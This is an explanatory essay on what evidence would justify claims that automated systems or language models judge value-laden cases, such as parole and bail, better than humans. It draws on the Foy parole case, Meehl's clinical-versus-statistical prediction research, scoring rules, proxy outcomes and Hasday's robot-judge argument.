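# What evidence would justify saying an automated system judges value-laden cases better than humans

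## What the claim says and what it leaves open

Courts, prisons and arbitrators use automated systems to help decide questions that involve values, such as whom to release or who should win a dispute. Some of these systems are little more than a points table. Others are large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can read a case file and write an opinion about it. Researchers have compared fixed rules with expert judgment since the 1920s, and more recently they have compared language models with judges and advisers. A recurring claim from this work is that the machine judges better. The claim can mean several things, because judging a case involves several tasks.

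### One parole decision, four tasks

In April 2023 the New York State Parole Board refused to release Kenneth Foy, who had served about 21 years. In December 2001 he shot a woman he knew from work, leaving her paralyzed from the neck down. The next day he fired on the police who came for him and hit a sergeant's helmet. This was his first prison term, his last disciplinary report was in 2010, and he had expressed remorse. He also had low scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from recorded characteristics. The board considered the scores but said release "would trivialize the harm you have caused your victims". Foy challenged the refusal in court, and the trial judge let it stand (Acker 2024, *Matter of Foy v New York State Parole Bd*).

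The board had to find the facts, including what Foy did, how the victim lives now, how Foy behaved in prison, and how to interpret his remorse. It had to predict, since New York law requires a "reasonable probability" that a released prisoner will live without breaking the law. It had to apply rules, including a list of factors it must consider and a regulation that requires it to name the COMPAS scale and give an individual reason if a refusal departs from the scores. And it had to weigh values, because the statute also bars a release that would "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law". No fact or forecast settles how much the gravity of a shooting should count against more than twelve years without a disciplinary report.

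Part of the lawsuit concerned the difference between predicting whether someone will reoffend and making a value judgment about his release. Foy argued that the board had departed from his low scores by calling his release incompatible with the welfare of society, so it owed him an explanation. Acker disagreed because the board had never disputed the scores and had instead found the aggravating factors more compelling. Even if the board had known for certain that Foy would never offend again, it could still have refused him for the same reason.

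A system can do well at one of these tasks and badly, or not at all, at another. COMPAS only predicts, and it uses only recorded information, whereas a judge may notice things that nobody recorded. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, gives expressions of remorse as an example, but adds that judges also pick up cues that carry no information. Language models applied legal rules more consistently than human judges did in experiments that the law professor Eric Posner reported in an April 2026 lecture, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Yet *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, from Scottish Legal News, reports that researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of the legal arguments could sway every major model they tested.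 If so, the side with the better lawyer gains an edge that the facts may not warrant. Applying rules can also fail when the rules are made up. O'Connor (2026), in *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied*, a statement from a Greens member of Tasmania's parliament, criticized the state's Parole Board for using fake case law generated by AI in setting parole conditions.

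### What makes a case value-laden

A *value-laden case* is a case whose right decision depends partly on how one weighs competing values, and not on facts alone. Parole is a standard example, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979) explains why. Nebraska's board could defer a release on four grounds:

- a substantial risk that the prisoner would break the conditions of parole
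- a release that would depreciate the seriousness of the crime or promote disrespect for law
- a substantially adverse effect on prison discipline
- a better chance of a law-abiding life after more treatment or training inside

Most of this is forecasting. The ground about the seriousness of the crime mixes a forecast with a valuation, and at oral argument the state's own lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that, while the risk ground was "purely predictive", this one was "even less susceptible to proof". The Court described the release decision as a mixture of facts and "purely subjective appraisals", and observed that no set of facts obliges a board to let someone out. It contrasted this with revoking parole, which starts from a plain question about the past: did the parolee break a condition? (Whether to send the person back to prison is a further question, and values enter there.)

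As a rough test, a case is value-laden if two competent deciders with the same facts and the same correct forecasts could still reasonably disagree about it.

By that test the class is wide. Bail can look like pure forecasting, at least where the law confines the judge to the risk of flight or rearrest. Somebody still has to say how much risk is too much, a choice that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call normative rather than empirical. Suppose that releasing a person who then offends has a cost of *R*, and that jailing a person who would not have offended has a cost of *D*. If the chance of an offense is *p*, jail has the lower expected cost when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is to say when

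*p* > *D* / (*D* + *R*).

If a mistaken release and a mistaken detention count equally, the threshold for detention is a 50 percent risk. If a mistaken release counts three times as much, the threshold is 25 percent. A defendant with a 35 percent risk would be released under the first weighting and detained under the second, and better forecasting cannot settle which weighting is right.

### Five blanks to fill

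A *superiority claim* is the claim that a system decides a stated class of cases better than a stated group of humans, by a stated standard. The *standard of correctness* is what the tester scores a verdict against, which may be a later outcome, an answer key, a higher court's ruling, a majority view or a panel's rating.

Public claims often state much less. In late 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections announced a new way of assigning prisoners to security levels, with a pilot due to start on December 1. Officials expected it to make predictions of future violence about 30 percent more accurate. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) noted that the announcement did not explain how this figure was calculated. *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026) added the correction that the system is a rules-based algorithm and does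 not use AI to classify prisoners. It is therefore a mechanical rule, which always gives the same result for the same inputs. The label makes little difference to the evidence needed, because a reader of the 30 percent figure would want to know the same five things about a language model.

- Which cases. The pilot covers selected men's prisons. A gain there would not automatically carry over to women's prisons, and still less to parole hearings.
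- Which humans. The figure alone names none. A 30 percent gain over an old scoring form is a different finding from a 30 percent gain over experienced officers who know the prisoners.
- Which standard of correctness. If the old method classified 60 prisoners in 100 correctly, "30 percent more accurate" could mean 78 correct. It could also mean 30 percent fewer errors, which gives 72. And somebody has to decide what counts as violence, and whether an assault that no officer recorded counts at all.
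- Which costs of error. A prisoner whom the system places too high loses freedom of movement and perhaps access to job training or college courses. One whom it places too low may hurt somebody. Two systems with the same number of errors can differ a great deal in which kind they make.
- Which conditions of use. A rule that beats officers on paper may change nothing if officers override it, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat a tool's accuracy, its performance against humans and its effect in human hands as separate questions.

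The standard of correctness deserves the most suspicion, since it can determine the result before any comparison is made. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, makes this point about the long record of statistical rules outperforming experts. In that record, "better" means better on average, on questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable data. Once both sides accept an average score as the measure, the best procedure is whatever maximizes that average, which is what statistical rules are designed to do. Recht calls this "metrical determinism". He does not dispute the record, but he objects that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and comparing scores cannot show whether they were right to do so.

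### Predicting, imitating, deciding better and being entitled to decide

People arguing about machine judgment tend to conflate four claims that each need their own evidence: that a system predicts some outcome better than humans do, that it predicts human verdicts well, that it decides better than humans do, and that it should be the one to decide.

A study of the board that refused Foy treats several of these separately. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) trained a model on 4,168 men whom the New York board released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 variables such as age, sentence and arrest history. When comparing a randomly chosen man who was rearrested within three years with one who was not, the model gave the rearrested man the higher risk about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second model, which predicted the board's own decisions,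 scored 77% on the same measure. Using what they call conservative assumptions, Laqueur and Copus estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without any rise in arrests.

It does not yet follow that the algorithm decides better than the board. A refusal like Foy's, of a low-risk man because of what he did, counts as a loss in that calculation but as a lawful use of discretion in Acker's court. Laqueur and Copus say they cannot determine whether the board is worse at judging risk or is giving priority to something else, such as retribution, and they do not advocate using their algorithm to guide parole. It still seems worth knowing how far the board's choices fall short on risk because, as they argue, people who care about retribution mostly care about risk as well.

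Critics of the board could make a stronger reply based on New York's 2011 amendment to its parole law, which the legislature passed to turn the board toward rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and away from the original crime. If the amendment means what the critics think, many of those refusals were errors after all. But arrest records cannot settle this argument, because it is about what the law is for.

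This step is easy to overlook. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses later reoffending as the "ground truth" for the decision. It counts denying parole as correct if the person later reoffends, and granting it as correct if the person does not. By that scoring, the board was wrong to deny Foy parole if he would not have reoffended, whatever the statute provides about the seriousness of his crime. The scoring suits a study of prediction, but as a measure of decisions it has what researchers call omitted payoffs, which are aims that the human decider pursued and the scoring leaves out. How much these omissions matter depends on the law. If a statute confines the judge to risk, better prediction contributes a great deal to better decisions, and only the choice of threshold remains. It contributes much less if the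 statute also lists retribution and respect for law.

Imitation falls short for a different reason. If the human verdict is the standard, the humans score 100 percent by definition, and a machine can at best tie. A model that copied the New York board perfectly would also refuse Foy and everyone else the board wrongly refused. Still, an imitator can outdo the people it copies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained to predict bail judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges. This may be because the model learned the judges' usual practice and dropped some of their noise, meaning unwanted variation among verdicts on equivalent cases. But the evidence for the improvement came from crime figures, since agreement with the judges could not have shown it.

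Even a perfect score for correct verdicts would leave open who ought to decide. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. The objection was to how the arbitrator reached the award, which a count of right and wrong awards would not measure. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, accepts that AI is valuable for managing information but holds that it should never displace the human role of judging. Posner's reasons are more institutional. Judges work inside a hierarchy of courts that responds to political and social pressure, and nobody can be sure that the reasons a model gives are what produced its answer. For a close call, he told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so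 we can argue about it." Someone who rejects these objections and thinks accuracy should settle who decides is taking a position about authority, which needs its own argument.

People can also reasonably think a system ought to decide a case without thinking it judges better than a human. Posner pointed to arbitration platforms, including one from the American Arbitration Association, that promise much faster and cheaper rulings. Two firms with a small dispute might sensibly choose such a system even if they believe a human arbitrator would judge slightly better.

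### Where people make such claims

In criminal justice, the claims mostly concern risk tools for bail, sentencing and parole. In legal disputes, they increasingly concern language models. One example is Zoe McCallum's November 2026 article "I would rather be judged by a robot – Claude", whose title names Anthropic's model. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, summarizes McCallum's argument as being that the model understands the law completely and is unaffected by things like the time of day. Downes adds that the same argument would extend to academic and career evaluation, but replies that people sense differences between cases that they cannot name. McCallum's points concern applying rules and being consistent, while Downes's concerns finding and weighing the facts, so both could be correct. In moral advice, the claims come from experiments in which raters compare a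 model's answer to a dilemma with a person's.

An evaluator checking a claim of this kind starts with the findings from a century of comparisons between rules and experts, then chooses a standard of correctness, selects the cases, and picks the human comparator and the statistical test. The test depends on the standard, which may be a later outcome, a fixed answer, blind ratings or, where no answer key exists, consistency and reasons. The evaluator can judge whether the evidence is enough only after these steps.

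## What comparisons of statistical and expert judgment have found since the 1920s

The earliest known comparison of a fixed rule with expert forecasts concerned parole, the same decision Kenneth Foy faced in New York. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to see whether anyone could predict which prisoners would break the law after release. He chose 21 facts about each man, including age, type of offense, past offenses and whether he had held a job. A man scored one point for each fact in his favor. According to Recht, one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 with fewer than five points did.

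Burgess also had forecasts from prison psychiatrists, who had sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and doubtful cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* turned such comparisons into a field of research, gives one version of the results, and Recht gives another. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's passage.

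| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, Meehl's version | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's score, Recht's version | 86% | 51% |

The two rows for the score probably reflect different cutoffs. Recht's figures come from predicting success for any man with at least ten points. If Burgess had demanded fewer points, he would have been wrong more often about the men who met the cutoff and right more often about the men who fell short, which is the pattern in Meehl's row. The cutoff therefore affects whether the score or the psychiatrists look more accurate. In Meehl's row, the psychiatrists are ahead on predictions of success and well behind on predictions of failure. In Recht's, the score is level with or ahead of both psychiatrists in each column. Meehl thought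 it safe to prefer the score, partly because it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists had set aside an unknown number as doubtful.

Accounts also differ on the number of cases and psychiatrists. Meehl's book gives 1,000 cases and two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl (1996) corrected the number of cases to 3,000, a thousand from each of three prisons, and mentioned three psychiatrists in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Every version supports the modest conclusion that a clerk adding up points could forecast parole about as well as psychiatrists who had access to all 21 facts. Illinois later adopted the score. For several decades it was the only statistical tool in use for predicting crime, according to Stevenson and Cox (2026) in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms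 in Criminal Justice*.

### Meehl's 1954 review

Meehl used *clinical judgment* to mean an expert combining information in their head, without a fixed rule. He compared it with mechanical rules, especially actuarial ones, which turn past frequencies into predictions. (An income limit for a tax credit is a mechanical rule but not an actuarial one.) He found 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly he defined a relevant study. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the experts' or better. Grove and Meehl report that the exception rested on inflated test statistics and should have counted as a tie.

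In one such comparison, Sarbin followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude score into an equation based on an earlier class. The university's counselors, most of whom held doctorates, had those two numbers plus further test results, an eight-page form filled out by the student, and an interview with the student. For the men, the equation's predictions had a correlation of .45 with actual grades, compared with .35 for the counselors' predictions. (A correlation of 0 means that the predictions carry no information about how grades will vary, and 1 means that they track the grades exactly.) For the women, the figures were .70 and .69. Meehl reported no significant difference in his book, but he and Grove later called the gap for men significant. With only 73 men, the earlier reading seems safer. Either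 way, the extra information gave the counselors no visible advantage.

The gap was much wider in a 1941 study by Wittman of 343 patients with schizophrenia who were about to receive electroshock therapy. Wittman's scale combined 30 ratings from each patient's history and psychiatric examination, using weights that she or her sources had chosen by judgment rather than calculated. It correctly classified 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff, and was also more accurate in the other four categories. Across all patients, accuracy works out to about 81% for the scale and 45% for the staff. Many of the 30 ratings were themselves psychiatric impressions, some quite vague. Evidently the staff could observe things that mattered but lost accuracy when they combined their observations.

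Some experts did about as well as a formula. In 1936 three members of the Harvard freshman dean's office each predicted the grades of 100 new students, and a formula predicted the same students' grades from school rank and examination scores. All four sets of predictions had correlations in the .60s with the actual grades, and the formula's correlation was the second highest.

Meehl was cautious about generalizing from the studies he reviewed. Nearly all of them tested predictions of success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. He called for more research on the kinds of situation in which each method works better.

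### What the later reviews found

Dawes, Faust and Meehl published a joint review in 1989, and their 1993 paper, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, listed ten areas in which formulas had outperformed experts, from bankruptcy to heart attacks. Its leading example was again parole. In 1977 and 1978, interviewers in Pennsylvania rated prisoners on their prospects under supervision, risk of future crime and potential for assault. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 final decisions and released about 85% of the prisoners. Within a year, roughly a quarter of those released had failed, for example by absconding or committing a crime. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the highest correlation was .06. A formula using only the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules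 reached a correlation of .22.

The formula clearly predicted outcomes better than the people it would replace, but it still predicted them poorly. Its correlation of .22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes, and Dawes and colleagues call this predictability "(very) modest".

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) analyzed 136 studies of health and human behavior and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinical prediction was substantially better in 6% to 16%. Neither method was substantially better in the remaining studies, which is why mechanical prediction could be more accurate on average without being substantially better in most studies.

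Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same research helps to reconcile these findings. They counted a study for one side only if the difference was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of .50 and .57. (Recht gives the threshold as five percentage points, which doesn't fit the first example.) By that count, 64 studies (47%) favored the formula, 64 (47%) were roughly equal and 8 (6%) favored the expert. The average is high because, as Recht notes, the formulas that won often won by a lot. If, to use invented numbers, the formula led by 20 points in 64 studies, tied in 64 and trailed by 10 points in 8, its average lead would be almost 9 points, even though it won in fewer than half of the studies.

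How to treat the ties depends on the question. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because formulas usually cost less, which makes sense for an institution choosing between methods. A claim that formulas are better requires more than a tie, and about half of these studies would not support it.

Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight studies that favored the expert had no obvious feature in common. Neither long experience nor more training made much difference. Grove and colleagues reported that experts did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews, where one might expect a skilled person to have an advantage.

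Two later reviews also favored statistical methods. Recht reports that Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compiled 48 predictions, of which 52% favored statistical methods, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favored clinical judgment. This is probably not fully independent confirmation, because reviewers of the same field draw on many of the same studies. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covered only hiring and education. It pooled 25 samples from 17 studies and made sure the formula never used information the expert lacked.

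| Outcome | Correlation for formulas | Correlation for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Success in job training | .31 | .16 |
| College or graduate grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

Their statement that formulas improve prediction by more than 50% comes from the job performance result, where .44 is 57% larger than .28. The last row is close to a tie, and it includes one small study in which faculty ratings beat the formula, .74 to .54.

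Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of the experts' poorer performance to inconsistency. An expert may give great weight to past achievements for one applicant and little for the next, and these shifts rarely have a real basis. Even a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgments tends to predict better than the expert did. This fits the finding that a model trained to imitate bail judges could do better than the judges at reducing crime.

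### Meehl's conditions and the broken leg

Meehl confined his argument to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. The expert and the formula must receive the same data, which can include interviews and impressions if someone has recorded them in a usable form, and both must be judged by their average success over many cases. Meehl thought open-ended questions still needed clinical expertise, and Recht stresses that Meehl never proposed doing away with clinicians.

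The best-known objection to formulas came from Meehl himself. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90%. Experts often believe that their cases contain many "broken legs", rare facts that obviously matter and that no formula includes.

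Meehl agreed that a clinician may notice such things, but he replied that an evaluator can score exceptions too. The evaluator can collect all the cases that clinicians said were different and count how often the clinicians were right.

When an expert reverses a formula's yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of the two is right, so reversals improve accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of them. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and an expert reverses it in 100. If the expert is right in 60 of those, the number of correct predictions rises to 820. If the expert is right in only 40, it falls to 780, even if a few of those 40 successes are memorable.

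Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings where researchers had tested this by 1993, experts who could see and adjust a formula's answer did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment on baseball awards, researchers correctly told participants that a simple rule about team standings picked the most valuable player 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often, and neither group on average matched the rule. In an earlier study of 543 college freshmen, which Meehl included in his book, counselors who knew the formula's prediction also tended to do slightly worse than the formula, although the result was of borderline statistical significance. Some cases are real exceptions to a formula, but experts seem to see too many of them.

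Meehl's reply applies only when an expert who departs from the formula is making a rival prediction, and in value-laden cases the expert may not be. The board that refused Foy made no such prediction, and counting later arrests could not show whether its refusal was a mistake.

### Why average scoring favors a statistical rule

Recht's argument that average scoring all but settles such a contest rests on a proof of only a few lines.

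Each case has recorded data and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens (say, a new offense) and 0 if it does not. A forecaster gives a prediction *p*. Somebody chooses a scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*) in advance to measure how good each prediction is, and the forecaster's result is the average score over all cases. Under Meehl's rules, two cases with the same data must get the same prediction, because the forecaster has no recorded basis for telling them apart.

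Now sort the cases into groups with identical data. If *q* is the share of a group in which the event happens, the group's average score is

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).

The only term in this expression that describes the people is *q*, the group's outcome rate. So once the scoring function is fixed, the best prediction for the group depends only on that rate.

The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, makes this concrete. It is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, (*p* − *y*)², and lower is better. Take ten parolees with identical records, three of whom reoffend, so that *q* is 0.3. The average score is

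0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*² = (*p* − 0.3)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero when *p* is 0.3, so the best forecast for each of the ten men is a 30% risk, which scores 0.21. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Predicting that nobody will reoffend scores 0.30, even though it is right for seven of the ten.

The same arithmetic shows how inconsistency worsens an expert's score. If an expert gives five of the ten men a 60% risk and the other five a 0% risk, on a hunch unrelated to the outcome, the average forecast is still 30%, but the expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

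This is Recht's metrical determinism, and it helps explain why the record is so one-sided. Recht also says that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition", but the proof concerns the best possible rule, which an evaluator can identify only after seeing all the outcomes. A real formula estimates the rates from earlier cases, and those estimates can be wrong. If 60% of similar men reoffended ten years ago, a formula built then will predict 60% for the group above and score 0.30. An expert who suspects that the rate has fallen and predicts 40% will score 0.22, which is better.

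Real formulas also have to simplify. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow more than two million different combinations, and he had at most 3,000 men, so nearly all the groups in the proof would have been empty. He had to assume that men with the same number of points were alike, and the proof doesn't show whether that assumption was good.

The expert may also know something that the data leave out. Suppose the hunch about the ten parolees came from a real difference, and all three men who reoffended were among the five given a 60% risk. The expert's score would then be 0.12, far better than 0.21, the best possible score for anyone with only the records. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the expert and the formula no longer have the same data. But it does mean the proof can't show that a particular formula beats a particular expert. Only a direct comparison can show that. The older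 studies are valuable because they made such comparisons, often with crude formulas that were nowhere near the theoretical best.

### Weaknesses in the older studies

Many of the studies broke Meehl's rule that the expert and the formula should have the same data. In most of the studies Grove and Meehl collected, the expert had extra information, and the formula never did. This makes the formulas' wins more impressive and the experts' wins hard to interpret. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which a critical care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories, so the result could mean that doctors combine information better or only that they had more of it. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed such judgments about survival.

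Another weakness, which Meehl acknowledged, was that some of his studies tested a formula on the same cases used to choose its weights. This made the formulas look better than they were, because some of the fit was luck. In one study that did test new cases, a crude index based on interview ratings had a correlation of .62 with the outcome in the cases used to build it and .52 in 47 new ones. The index still beat the judges who had supplied the ratings, since their own overall predictions were no better than chance.

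A standard correction shows how large the effect can be. Dawes and colleagues describe it in terms of *R*², the share of variation in the outcome that a formula accounts for. With *k* predictors and *n* cases, chance alone yields an expected *R*² of about *c* = *k*/(*n* − 1), and the corrected value is

(*R*² − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If a formula with ten predictors and 50 cases has an apparent correlation of .60, *R*² is .36 and *c* is about .20, so the corrected *R*² is about .20 and the correlation falls to .44. An expert with a correlation of .50 would therefore do worse than the formula before the correction but better after it. The inflation nearly disappears with 3,000 cases and no fitted weights, which is why Grove and Meehl regard it as negligible for Burgess's score. It mattered more for Kuncel and colleagues, whose strictest adjustment eliminated the formulas' advantage for two of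 the five outcomes but did not reverse it.

Some of the studies also scored experts on a task they had not been doing. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, then usually fatal, from biopsy slides. Einhorn found almost no relation between their overall ratings and how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the pathologists' more specific ratings did better. But the pathologists had been asked to rate severity, and they might have answered differently if asked to forecast survival. Similarly, Dawes found that grade averages predicted success in graduate school better than an admissions committee's ratings did. But committee members may also care about the mix of research interests in a class or about giving someone a chance, and neither would make their ratings better predictors.

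These problems don't overturn the general finding in favor of formulas, because the experts usually had more information and still seldom won. The size of the formulas' lead is much less certain. A figure such as "10% more accurate" is an average over very different comparisons, some of which were unfair to the experts or to the formulas, and nobody should expect it to hold for a new system in a new court.

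### What carries over to value-laden cases

The record bears directly on one part of a value-laden case, the forecast. If a parole decision turns partly on whether a prisoner will reoffend, and good records exist for similar prisoners, then a carefully built formula will probably forecast this at least as well as a board member would. Someone who claims the opposite for a particular board should be able to produce its track record. (For bail and parole there is the further difficulty that nobody sees how the people who stayed in custody would have behaved.)

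Better forecasts may still leave most of the decision to value judgments. In Pennsylvania, about 25% of parolees failed within a year, and the formula's predictions had a correlation of .22 with outcomes. A simple linear formula that weak would give most prisoners a risk somewhere between 15% and 35%. A board that considered a mistaken release and a mistaken detention equally bad would release anyone with a risk below 50%, which is almost everyone. If it considered a mistaken release three times as bad, its threshold would fall to 25%, and it would keep roughly half of the prisoners inside. Weaker forecasts put more people close to the average risk, so a modest disagreement about values can change what happens to more of them.

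None of the comparisons from the past century tests how well anyone sets that threshold. In Recht's proof, the relative weights of different errors are part of the scoring function, which somebody has to choose before the comparison starts. For some considerations in a parole statute, such as whether release would depreciate the seriousness of a crime, there may be no later event to count.

These comparisons also give only limited support to claims about language models. The methods that outperformed experts were mostly fixed formulas that gave the same answer to the same facts and drew on evidence about the outcome being predicted. A language model that reads a file and offers an opinion can give different answers to the same file, and its training may never have included the outcomes of similar cases. Finding out whether it forecasts better than a judge would require a new comparison.

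Even choosing the data for a forecast can involve values. Burgess's 21 factors included the nationality of a prisoner's father, and Stevenson and Cox note that the Chicago sociologists built race into their tools. The tool that Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck developed at Harvard in the same period used neither race nor ethnicity. Researchers could measure how much accuracy such a factor adds, but that would not settle whether a parole board may hold a father's nationality against a prisoner.

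## Choosing the standard of correctness

Nearly all the comparisons in Meehl's tradition scored predictions against a later event, such as a new crime or a college grade. Value-laden cases can also be judged by other standards, and the refusal to parole Kenneth Foy could be right by some standards and wrong by others.

| Standard of correctness | Question about Foy's refusal | What a high score shows |
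|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Would he have offended again? | The decider foresees the event being counted |
| Answer derived from a rule | Did the law require or forbid the refusal? | The decider reads the rule as the author of the answer key does |
| Reversal by a higher court | Did the reviewing court let it stand? | The decider's verdicts survive review |
| Majority of peers | Would most parole commissioners have refused him? | The decider votes as the group votes |
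| Expert rating | Do qualified raters approve of the refusal? | The raters like the decider's verdicts or reasons |

The results in the last column don't directly measure how good the decisions are. To use any of them to claim that a system judges better than humans, an evaluator needs an argument that the score tracks good decisions in that class of cases.

In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) describes three ways one could argue that a "robot judge", his term for an AI system that decides cases, is more accurate than a human judge. On the consensus path, everyone with a stake in the matter simply accepts that the machine is more accurate. On the comparison path, people agree on what a type of decision is for and how to measure success, then show that the machine scores higher. On the process path, the argument is that the machine follows a procedure more likely to produce correct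 verdicts, so no score is needed.

### Later outcomes

Comparing a system with humans by outcomes requires an agreed goal and later events that show whether a decision met it. Most areas of law lack at least one of these. Sentencing has no agreed goal, because judges may pursue retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation, and nobody has settled how to rank them. In contract law, lawyers broadly agree that a court should find out what the parties intended, but no later event reveals that intention. Bail comes closest to meeting both requirements. The law mostly requires judges to prevent flight and danger while jailing as few people as possible, although critics dispute whether missed court dates and re-arrests measure flight or danger.

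Researchers often have to settle for a *proxy outcome*, a measurable event that stands in for what the decision is meant to achieve. A well-known warning about proxies comes from American health systems, which use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind, which affects millions of patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which looks like a reasonable proxy for illness because sick people usually need more care.

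But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because they have less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm flagged for extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%.

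An evaluator who checked this algorithm's forecasts against later bills could easily have missed the problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives near a clinic and runs up $10,000 in costs, while the other struggles to get appointments and runs up $6,000. A nurse who ranks them as equally needy is right about their health, but an algorithm that puts the first patient well ahead would score better on costs. Its lead over the nurse would grow as access to care became more unequal. A larger sample would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

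Obermeyer and colleagues found the error because they had data on patients' health as well as their costs, and could compare the two by race. Anyone using a proxy should likewise check it against a more direct measure of what matters, at least in a sample, and should do so separately for groups whom doctors or police treat differently.

Even a perfect measure of one outcome leaves out the other things a decision should take into account, known as omitted payoffs. An outcome score can therefore support a claim about better decisions only where the law allows the decider to consider that outcome alone.

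### Answers derived from a rule

Sometimes a rule and the facts together determine the answer. Hasday's example is the electronic umpire that baseball introduced in its top minor league, which tracks each pitch and calls it a ball or a strike. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong. Even opponents concede that the machine is more accurate, and Major League Baseball uses the technology to grade its human umpires. This is Hasday's only example of the consensus path, and he argues that courts have nothing like it.

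He calls a pitch or a legal case determinate if every judge who had reviewed all the evidence would agree on it. The others are indeterminate, because disagreement would remain about the rule, the facts or both. In every 100 cases, let *A* be the number that are determinate and *B* the number that are not. Let *C* be the share of determinate cases that humans get wrong, and *D* the share that the machine gets wrong. Now assume the worst about the machine, namely that it is wrong in every indeterminate case and the humans are right. It still makes fewer mistakes overall if

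*A* × (*C* − *D*) > *B*.

With 95 determinate pitches, a human error rate of 8% and a flawless machine, the left side of the inequality is 7.6 and the right side is 5, so even a skeptic should accept that the machine is more accurate. At those error rates, the inequality holds only if at least 93 cases in 100 are determinate. If half of the cases are indeterminate, it cannot hold at any human error rate.

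Courts are closer to the second situation. People tend not to pay lawyers to fight over obvious cases, whereas an umpire has to call every pitch. Hasday suggests that asylum claims, foreclosures and patent applications may be closer to baseball, because lawyers play a smaller part in choosing those cases. He also acknowledges that his worst-case assumption is harsher than it needs to be. But an evaluator who wants to relax it has to say how often the machine is right in the indeterminate cases, and a rule can't help determine that.

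Even the strike zone has more than one definition. Under the written rule, it is a three-dimensional space over home plate, so a pitch that just clips the bottom of the front or the top of the back is a strike. Umpires usually call such pitches balls, as players and fans expect. Baseball's officials eventually made the electronic zone flat, contrary to their own rule book, to bring it closer to those expectations. Under the rule book, the original machine had been right about these pitches and the umpires wrong. The new zone reversed that, although neither had become any better or worse at tracking the ball.

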